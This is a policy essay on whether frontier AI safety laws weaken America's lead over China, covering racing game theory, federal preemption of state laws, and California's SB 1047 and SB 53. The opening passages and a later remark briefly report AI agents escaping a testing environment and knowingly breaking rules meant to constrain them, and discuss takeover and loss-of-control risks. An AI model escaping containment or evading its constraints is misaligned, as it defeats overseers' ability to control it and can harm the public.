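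Rendall and colleagues cite METR's and OpenAI's reports on the attack, together with an incident report by Britain's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. This is a reason to take accidents seriously, but it is weaker evidence about the value of legal rules. California's SB 53 was already in effect and did not prevent the attack, but it lets developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. An outside auditor might have noticed that the agents could get out, or might have missed it as OpenAI did. Opponents of new laws can also point out that the public learned a good deal from OpenAI's own report, although a legal duty to report matters more for a company that would rather keep quiet.

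The attack did far less damage than safety advocates fear. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to The Indian Express. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic at $1 billion. The forecast is based largely on one incident, and nobody yet knows how much worse such failures get as AI systems become more capable.

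Haste can also backfire by making AI models easier to steal. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which only the top level can reliably stop a determined, well-resourced state. They report that experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3, and they doubt that any quick fix could bring a company to level 4 or 5 within a few months. If a company saves two months by neglecting security and China then steals its model, the company's country may lose far more than it gained.

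Abiri argues that deregulation leaves countries open to cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, later puts biological weapons within reach of small groups, and in the long term removes the tools for controlling AGI. But one of the safeguards he defends, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, applies to the companies that make the DNA, not to AI developers. An opponent of audits for AI developers can consistently support it.

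The claim that distrust slows adoption, which the Action Plan also makes, is less well supported. A serious accident would probably deepen distrust, but a safety law wouldn't necessarily build trust, since customers may care more about a product's record. There is better evidence that security problems take time to repair, such as Anthropic's postponed training run. A rule that made companies fix such problems earlier might reduce the country's lead less than the problems do.

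### Two papers against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view that a country should put speed first to reach AGI before its rivals, and so avoid any rule that might slow it down. People who hold this view usually expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate everyone else. The two philosophers at first accept this assumption and treat the race as a game between two countries. The table shows how well one country does in each outcome, where higher numbers are better.

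| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the second row, a race between both countries is worth less, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including AI takeover, misuse and nuclear war. In the third, the reward for racing alone is lower. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. The leader must also keep control of its AI to use its lead.

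In the last row, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better (1 against 0) if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is therefore true only of strict dominance. Restraint comes out ahead only because, as they go on to argue, it makes the rival less likely to race.

Their numbers show how much less likely. Let *q* be the chance that the rival races if this country does, and *r* the chance that it races if this country holds back. The average result of racing is 3 − 2*q*, and that of restraint is 3 − 3*r*. Restraint is better if

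*r* < ⅔ × *q*.

If China were 90 percent likely to race against a racing America, American restraint would have to lower that probability below 60 percent for restraint to be the better choice. The 60 percent threshold is only an illustration, because only the order of the numbers in the table is meant seriously. But it shows how much depends on Beijing's response, about which there is little evidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

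A simple model that they borrow in another part of their paper bears more directly on legislation. In it, AI is safe as long as a developer's capabilities stay below the level it knows how to handle. Tests can show that the developer is about to cross that level, but this is of little use if nobody can make it stop, and a race makes stopping harder. Applied to American law, the model is a stronger argument for the FRONTIER Act's suspension power than for a duty to publish test results. It also supports slower development in general, because if progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

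In their October 2026 paper with the two philosophers, Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence. The first is that the United States could lose. The second is that the race could lead to war, because AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis and makes it harder to judge who is stronger. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may also want to strike first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that leaders would attack a nuclear power over a technology that still sounds like science fiction, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The third danger is that humans lose control of AI, in which case neither country wins.

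They also reply to Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of the lead to work on safety. They argue that China would have to stand by while America pulls ahead, and the US government would have to want to use the lead this way. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

Both papers argue persuasively against an all-out race, and therefore against treating competition with China as a sufficient reason to reject any proposed rule. Neither settles whether a legislator should vote for a yearly audit. A country can require audits and still compete hard, and an American law does not directly stop a Chinese developer from losing control of its own AI.

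### An illustrative weighing

The balance premise compares two risks. A rule makes the country safer if

cut in the chance of an accident × harm of the accident > rise in the chance of losing the lead × harm of losing it.

Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a severe accident by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing the lead by the same amount. The rule is worth having only if the accident would be worse than losing the lead.

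But the two changes need not be equal. Suppose a rule prevents one in ten severe accidents. The table shows how bad an accident must be, compared with losing the lead, for the rule to be worth having.

| Chance of a severe accident without the rule | Rule raises the chance of losing the lead by 1 point | Rule raises it by 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than equally bad | More than a tenth as bad |
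| 1% | More than 10 times as bad | More than equally bad |
| 0.1% | More than 100 times as bad | More than 10 times as bad |

The two sides disagree most about one of these inputs, the chance of a severe accident. Trump says that the things critics fear won't happen, and if he is right, a rule has no risk to reduce. Amodei thinks enormous damage is possible within a year. There are no past catastrophes to calculate the chance from, and a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which Rendall and colleagues quote, found it hard to be very confident either way about the risk from power-seeking AI. The chance of losing the lead is easier to estimate, at least for a modest rule, because one can compare the expected delay with a lead of seven or eight months.

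People also disagree about whether losing the lead to China would be worse than losing control of AI. Bessent says that "nothing else would matter" once China led. If so, hardly any rule that risked the lead could be justified. But nothing else would matter after human extinction either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than domination by a rival, though they leave this difference out of their table. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning. In that model, larger gains for the winner leave less room for an agreement.

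The calculation needs two adjustments, one that strengthens the case for the rule and one that weakens it. A leader that loses control of its AI cannot benefit from its lead, so the lead is worth less when loss of control is more likely. But if less careful developers would take over the lead, the rule prevents fewer accidents than it seems to.

### Rules that serve both aims

Some safety rules involve little trade-off with staying ahead of China. Protecting model weights helps prevent theft by rivals, who could use them to catch up, and by criminals, who could use them to cause harm. This protection costs money, but a country that wants to keep its lead has reason to pay for it even without safety concerns. Incident reporting takes staff time after something has gone wrong, but it need not delay a release. It also lets the government warn other developers about the same weakness. If the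 reports stay confidential, China learns little from them.

Sharing safety research with a rival can serve both aims too. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent AI. The parallel is imperfect because permissive action links do not improve the weapon itself, whereas a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful.

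Waiting periods, limits on capability and powers to suspend a model do force a trade-off, because they can delay or restrict AI development. How much they hold back development depends partly on what triggers them. A waiting period delays every model it covers, including the safe ones. If officials can suspend a model only after a test reveals a specific danger, models that pass are delayed only by the time the tests take.

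## The case for overriding US state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress has not yet given anyone the power to audit or suspend a frontier model. The American laws that deal with catastrophic risks from these models come from California, New York and Illinois. Since the spring of 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. They argue mainly that a patchwork of state laws would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

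### From many rulebooks to a lost race

States write differing AI laws, and a company that operates nationwide has to spend time complying with all of them. Supporters of a federal override argue that Chinese developers, who answer to one national government, avoid this delay and catch up, so Congress should override the states. At a discussion covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a time "very critical to the global competitiveness of the American AI ecosystem".

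The comparison with China is fair on uniformity, because national regulators write China's AI rules. But those rules make it harder to release a chatbot than California's do, so China's example may support having national rules but not making them lenient.

As a made-up example, suppose California's law costs a developer $8 million a year, and the differences in New York's and Illinois's laws add $1 million each. A federal law exactly as strict as California's would save the developer the $2 million that comes from those differences. If Congress overrode all three laws and put nothing in their place, the developer would save all $10 million, but $8 million of that would come from having no rules at all. Politicians who call for "one federal standard" may mean either outcome. The complaint that state laws differ can only justify saving the $2 million.

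### How much of the patchwork concerns frontier models

David Sacks warned at Davos about 1,200 different state laws, a figure close to the number of bills that legislators had proposed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. Only 131 of them, about 12 percent, became law, and only one of those, SB 53, was aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after CCIA published its count, and Illinois followed in 2026.

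Other state laws do affect the same companies. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires watermarks on AI-generated content. A developer that offers a chatbot may also have to follow state rules on protecting children. These laws add to a company's legal work, but rules about how people use a finished product are unlikely to delay training a better one.

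CSIS found that the frontier laws also share the same core duties. When laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. If one state allows 15 days for reporting an incident and another allows 72 hours, a company that always reports within 72 hours complies with both. Its burden is then that of the strictest law plus some legal work on definitions, which is much less than the combined burden of all the laws.

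This does not work if two laws contradict each other. At a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, reported by Keith, Schruers gave an example from online safety. Some laws require companies to verify their users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. That is a good reason for Congress to set one rule on age verification, but the differences among frontier laws are milder.

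Schruers also argued that inconsistent laws burden small businesses most. That is a reason to harmonise laws other than SB 53, which exempts small businesses from most of its duties.

### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published the group's estimate of $600 billion in federal savings through 2035. He attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue, assuming companies would adopt AI faster without the state laws.

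If the federal government collects about 17 cents in tax on each extra dollar of output, faster adoption would have to add roughly $3.3 trillion to output to raise $561 billion in revenue. That is around 1 percent of what the American economy is likely to produce over the period. AI might well add that much, but Wagener's argument depends on state laws preventing that gain.

Laws on hiring software or medical AI could conceivably slow adoption in thousands of companies, but a law that makes a few developers publish safety documents could hardly do so. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it, would leave state rules for users and deployers of AI in place. So even if Wagener's total is right, the bill would not produce most of the savings he estimates.

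His estimate also has little bearing on China, unless winning the race means spreading AI through the economy.

### The moratorium and the Republicans who rejected it

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so the moratorium did not need Democratic votes. Its main Senate champion was Ted Cruz, who had called on America to outrace China. The moratorium contained no federal safety duties, so it would have left frontier developers with no safety standard to meet.

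On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. At least 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted against a measure that their party's leaders had defended as a way to beat China. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz joined the majority once he had lost. Still, enough Republicans opposed the moratorium to defeat it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a deal with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years, then abandoned the compromise and moved to strike the whole provision. She said Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed federal protections of its own, such as a law on children's online safety.

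A senator can believe that losing to China would be terrible and still vote as Blackburn did. The moratorium covered far more than frontier models. A state law against sexual deepfakes or manipulative chatbots for children may prevent a good deal of harm while barely reducing American developers' lead. Such a senator could accept the prize premise but reject the premise that these laws appreciably slow the best American developers.

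Some Republicans have other reasons. Josh Hawley of Missouri regards dangerous AI as a security problem in its own right. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, he described his bill as modest and said that Congress needed "to make sure that we're tracking the national security risks". Utah state representative Doug Fiefia thinks states should keep authority over child safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He calls the states "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can test different approaches. This division would favour federal rules for frontier models, but he objects to freezing state laws for years while the technology changes.

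In later proposals, supporters of preemption made concessions to these objections. They exempted child safety laws and state governments' purchases of AI, and some added federal duties for developers.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in late 2025 with the defence bill that Congress passes every year, which suited an argument about national security. President Trump warned that China would "easily catch us" and demanded that Congress put a federal standard into that bill or pass it separately. Congress did neither in 2025. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts the defence bill as the second failed attempt in Congress.

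Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It was printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He did not name China. He complained that fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond state borders. Only the first complaint directly concerns the speed of American developers.

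The order attacks state laws in several ways:

- A Justice Department task force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, can sue on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose the part of their federal broadband money that does not pay for building networks, as far as federal law allows.
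- Agencies must consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Otherwise it left the national standard to Congress, though it directed the president's advisers to draft a proposal. In the meantime, Trump wanted to move against the most burdensome state laws. If he had succeeded immediately, developers would have had no standard until Congress acted.

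The clearest result came in Colorado, whose 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination the order had singled out. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026). In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the state had dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but it did not establish that Washington can override such a law.

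In July, the FTC proposed a statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no such authority. Even if the FTC is right, its theory covers only laws that change what a model tells its users. SB 53 instead requires companies to publish safety frameworks, so a challenge to it would need a different argument, perhaps that it forces companies to speak against their will. The order directs Commerce to look for laws that compel speech in this way.

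### A Republican bill in Utah

The administration also pressured legislators directly. Early in 2026, Fiefia sponsored HB 286, a Utah bill that would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It used the same thresholds as California. It would also have required child protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use.

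On February 12, a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that the administration was "categorically opposed" to a Utah AI bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate.

The letter is easier to understand as an objection to any state rule on frontier models than as a complaint about a patchwork of state laws. A developer that already complied with California's law could have reused most of its work in Utah. The child protection plan and the right for whistleblowers to sue would have added burdens, but legislators could have removed either one. "Unfixable" is therefore a strange description if the problem was differences between states.

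Fiefia won a state Senate primary that June with 69.5 percent of the vote against a sitting Republican senator. One primary is weak evidence about AI policy, but opposing the White House on the issue evidently did not keep him from winning. He plans to reintroduce his bill in the next session.

### From a light standard to federal audits

On March 20, 2026, the White House followed the order with a legislative framework, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That wording committed the administration to a light standard as well as a single one. Schruers said the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Congress did not enact it.

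On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that combined preemption with new duties for large developers. In an op-ed presenting the draft, they stressed the need for uniform rules and argued that only a bipartisan policy would last, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn leading state laws into national standards.

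In return, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how developers build AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. The federal audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court. Their fear was reasonable, because training determines much of a chatbot's behaviour, and a company could argue that a rule about that behaviour is really a rule about how to train the chatbot.

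After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill with narrower preemption, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23. In an announcement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he saw flaws. The table compares both proposals with California's law, using the bill's text (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) and her office's summary.

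| | California's SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside audits | None | Every six months | Every year, with continuous assessment of the largest |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
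| Effect on state laws | None | No state rules on building models for three years | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |

Both proposals would require more of developers than SB 53 does. In the earlier example, a federal law that cost $12 million a year would end the patchwork and still leave the developer $2 million worse off. An opponent who thinks the content of safety rules would make America lose its lead should therefore like the FRONTIER Act even less than the state laws it would displace.

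Its sponsors nevertheless defended it as good for American competitiveness. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Trahan promised to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", and Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States the global leader in AI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, went further, saying that both innovation and guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". She cited an advanced AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that same week.

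The bill's preemption clause bars "new" obligations, which could be read as sparing laws already in force, but the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The federal duties replacing state ones would also take time to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the largest developers would not need a licensed verification body until a year after the first suitable one became available. If state duties lapsed on the day the bill became law, some could have no federal equivalent for months, a gap that a later preemption date would close.

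The bill also omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. It does not preempt state laws on that subject, so state protections would probably survive, but employees in states without them would gain none.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, saw support for disclosure and outside audits among both large developers and safety advocates, but the dispute over preemption was harder to settle.

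### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is national in scope, but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It therefore cannot displace state laws.

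The Accord weakens one argument against mandatory audits, because companies that have agreed to outside auditors can't easily claim that any outside audit would hand China the lead. They can still object to the terms of a law, because a voluntary agreement gives them more say over what the auditor sees and what happens if they fail the audit.

### After the midterms

In November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They take control of both chambers in January, which makes another moratorium without federal rules very unlikely. But they are four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end Senate debate on their own bills, and about 31 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of overriding a veto by Trump.

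Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on November 19, would replace the ceiling on state rules with a federal minimum that states could exceed. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte.

A federal floor guarantees some protection in every state, but it does not end the patchwork. In the earlier example, New York and Illinois could keep the differences that cost the developer $2 million, as long as those differences made their laws stricter. It may also be hard to tell which law is stricter. A state might require faster reports than federal law does but define an incident more narrowly, and a court would have to decide which law protects people better.

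At the December 1 panel, Schruers said that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to adopt the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. If a federal floor is high enough, states have less reason to go beyond it, and companies get much of the uniformity they want, though under stricter rules.

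Congress can also respond to China without overriding state laws. House leaders of both parties support adding limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill, after an attempt to add preemption to last year's bill failed. Members who fear a Chinese lead in AI can vote for the export limits and still defend their own state's AI law.

Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any new law would be. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier safety rules but considers the outcome uncertain under divided government. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, will join the House in the new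 Congress.

The patchwork of state AI laws may grow. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, had warned in May that preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws.

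## Competitiveness arguments over California's AI safety bills

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a frontier AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's much milder bill on the same subject. In both years OpenAI told state officials that leaving rules for frontier AI to the states would weaken America's position against China.

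### What the two bills required

SB 1047 would have regulated how developers train and release their most expensive models, while SB 53 mostly regulates what they publish. The comparison below is based on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
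| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue |
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the model down | No specific requirement |
| Before release | Risk assessment, and no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Published summary of risk assessments |
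| Outside audit | Mandatory | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first offence and $300 million after that. Its largest fines were for models that caused deaths, damage or theft, or that put the public in imminent danger, whereas SB 53 fines a company for breaking its rules, for example by failing to publish a safety framework.

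SB 1047 would also have changed liability law. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) explained that under the bill, developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, and their liability would depend on the quality of their safety plans. SB 53 has no such liability rule.

SB 53 began as a stricter bill. To meet opponents' objections, legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

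### The warning that companies would leave

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made the best-known version of this prediction in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. As evidence, she cited Meta's recent decision to withhold some advanced models from Europe because of the rules there.

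Other opponents repeated the warning. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, quoted Lofgren and predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state (OpenAI, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cited her letter. Meta complained that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development and deployment, according to ThePrint. These statements add little to Lofgren's one example, a product that Meta kept from European customers, though it could go on developing the same models in the United States.

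Leaving California might not exempt a company from SB 53. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the law is not explicitly limited to developers based in California. A company that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would probably still have to comply, and giving up those customers would mean leaving the world's fourth-largest economy.

A move to Texas would help China only if it made American researchers less productive. This is possible because the Bay Area's researchers and start-ups learn from one another, and scattering them could slow the whole industry. Kwon came close to this argument when he said that California's concentration of AI companies supports the national lead, but he gave no evidence that SB 1047 would disperse those companies.

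### The warning about open models

Small companies often build on open models, which larger companies release for anyone to download. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing these models if developers could be held liable for what other people did with them. She also thought that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

Anthropic described the liability rule more narrowly than Lofgren did, as covering foreseeable harm and taking the developer's precautions into account. But a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that strangers have already downloaded, so a cautious company might well have kept its models closed under SB 1047. After the Assembly amended the bill in August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats wrote in another letter that they still saw "substantial problems" with its construction.

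SB 1047 could most plausibly have helped China by reducing the number of free American models. Developers who want a free model choose between American and Chinese ones, so more of them would probably have chosen Chinese ones. Lofgren worried about American competitiveness but did not mention China. Chinese open models had taken the lead on OpenRouter by July 2026, even though SB 1047 never became law.

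The objection hardly applies to SB 53, which doesn't make developers liable for misuse or require them to be able to shut a model down. Its security provisions cover unreleased model weights, so a company can still release its models' weights.

### The warning about China

In 2024, Kwon argued that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over countries like China. He added that the country would be less well protected if states competed with federal agencies for the few experts on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Both arguments are about who should write the rules, so they would not count against a federal law with the same content as SB 1047.

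OpenAI's letter to Newsom a year later, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), was blunter. Lehane wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would "benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if rules had impeded California's aerospace industry. He also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires environmental reviews of building projects and which many Californians blame for long delays.

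That comparison doesn't fit SB 53, which does not make developers wait for approval. The week before, OpenAI had announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice, which Lehane himself said already had requirements similar to many that California was considering. A company that meets those requirements for Europe should lose little extra time by meeting them in California.

The remaining burden would be duplicated work. To reduce it, Lehane proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 partly does this by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own.

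According to Brookings, some venture capital investors worried that customers and buyers would come to expect SB 53's safety procedures even from start-ups the law didn't cover, which would raise those companies' costs. Other investors saw good procedures as a sign that a company was ready to grow. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that large technology companies spent millions on a late campaign against the bill.

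### How supporters answered

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety plans and hardly discussed the plans themselves. But someone who thinks that only Congress should regulate frontier models can oppose the bill without finding fault with a particular provision.

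On national security, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from the senator's office, cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. Their support shows that some security experts did not think the bill would benefit China, but it doesn't establish how much delay the bill would have caused.

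*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" and stressed that it had no licensing regime. Developers therefore would not have had to wait for a licence. They could still have lost time deciding whether a model's risk was "unreasonable", especially with a nine-figure fine at stake.

Supporters of SB 53 cited competition as a reason to pass it. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said that developers of increasingly powerful models might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A law that binds every large developer removes that temptation within the United States, but it doesn't stop developers from being tempted to cut corners to compete with a Chinese rival outside the law's reach, which is what worries opponents.

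### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic at first said it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred, which it thought too rigid while researchers were still working out how to make models safe. After the August 2024 amendments, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He said companies like his could handle the compliance burden, and the changes had greatly reduced his worry that the bill would hurt innovation.

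Amodei also warned that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes, and he criticized SB 1047's supporters for recognizing this too late. He preferred SB 53, which Anthropic praised for requiring disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic also noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had similar safety frameworks and still competed vigorously.

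By November 2026, Amodei wanted the federal government to be able to block dangerous models before they caused harm. He had allowed for such a change in 2024, when he wrote that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once researchers knew more about which precautions worked. Neither his letter on SB 1047 nor the company's endorsement of SB 53 mentions China, although the endorsement ends with a hope of maintaining American leadership in AI.

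### Newsom's reasons and the expert report

China is also absent from both of Newsom's messages. In his veto message, he wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also feared it might curtail innovation. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if it rested on evidence.

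In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's explanation about small models. Weeks earlier, Newsom had worried about the bill's chilling effect on small developers, but now he objected that it left them out. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reasons were concern for the industry, its lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. Newsom's signing of SB 53 gives some support to these doubts, because that bill adds a revenue threshold that limits most of its duties to even fewer companies.

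After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for advice on regulating frontier models. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The report also discussed incident reporting and independent evaluation, and advised legislators to ask what risks AI adds to those of existing technologies such as search engines.

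The experts compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. Developers know the most about their models' dangers, and the experts thought sharing this knowledge would allow informed oversight "without stifling innovation". The comparison is a good argument for the benefits of disclosure, but it offers little evidence of how much disclosure would hinder companies in a fast-moving industry, because cigarette makers were not in a technological race with foreign rivals.

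In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom credited the report with showing how to balance innovation and safety. He presented California's law as a model for other places while Congress failed to act, and asked legislators to align the law with any federal standard at least as protective. On competition, he was mostly concerned with California's place as the home of the AI industry.

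### What happened after SB 53 took effect

Testing the exodus prediction requires a baseline from before the law. California was then home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It also had 15.7 percent of American AI job advertisements in 2024, compared with 8.8 percent for Texas, and Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI. The job and funding figures are the better baseline because the figure of 32 was probably not a new count. Newsom had already used it in his veto message a year earlier.

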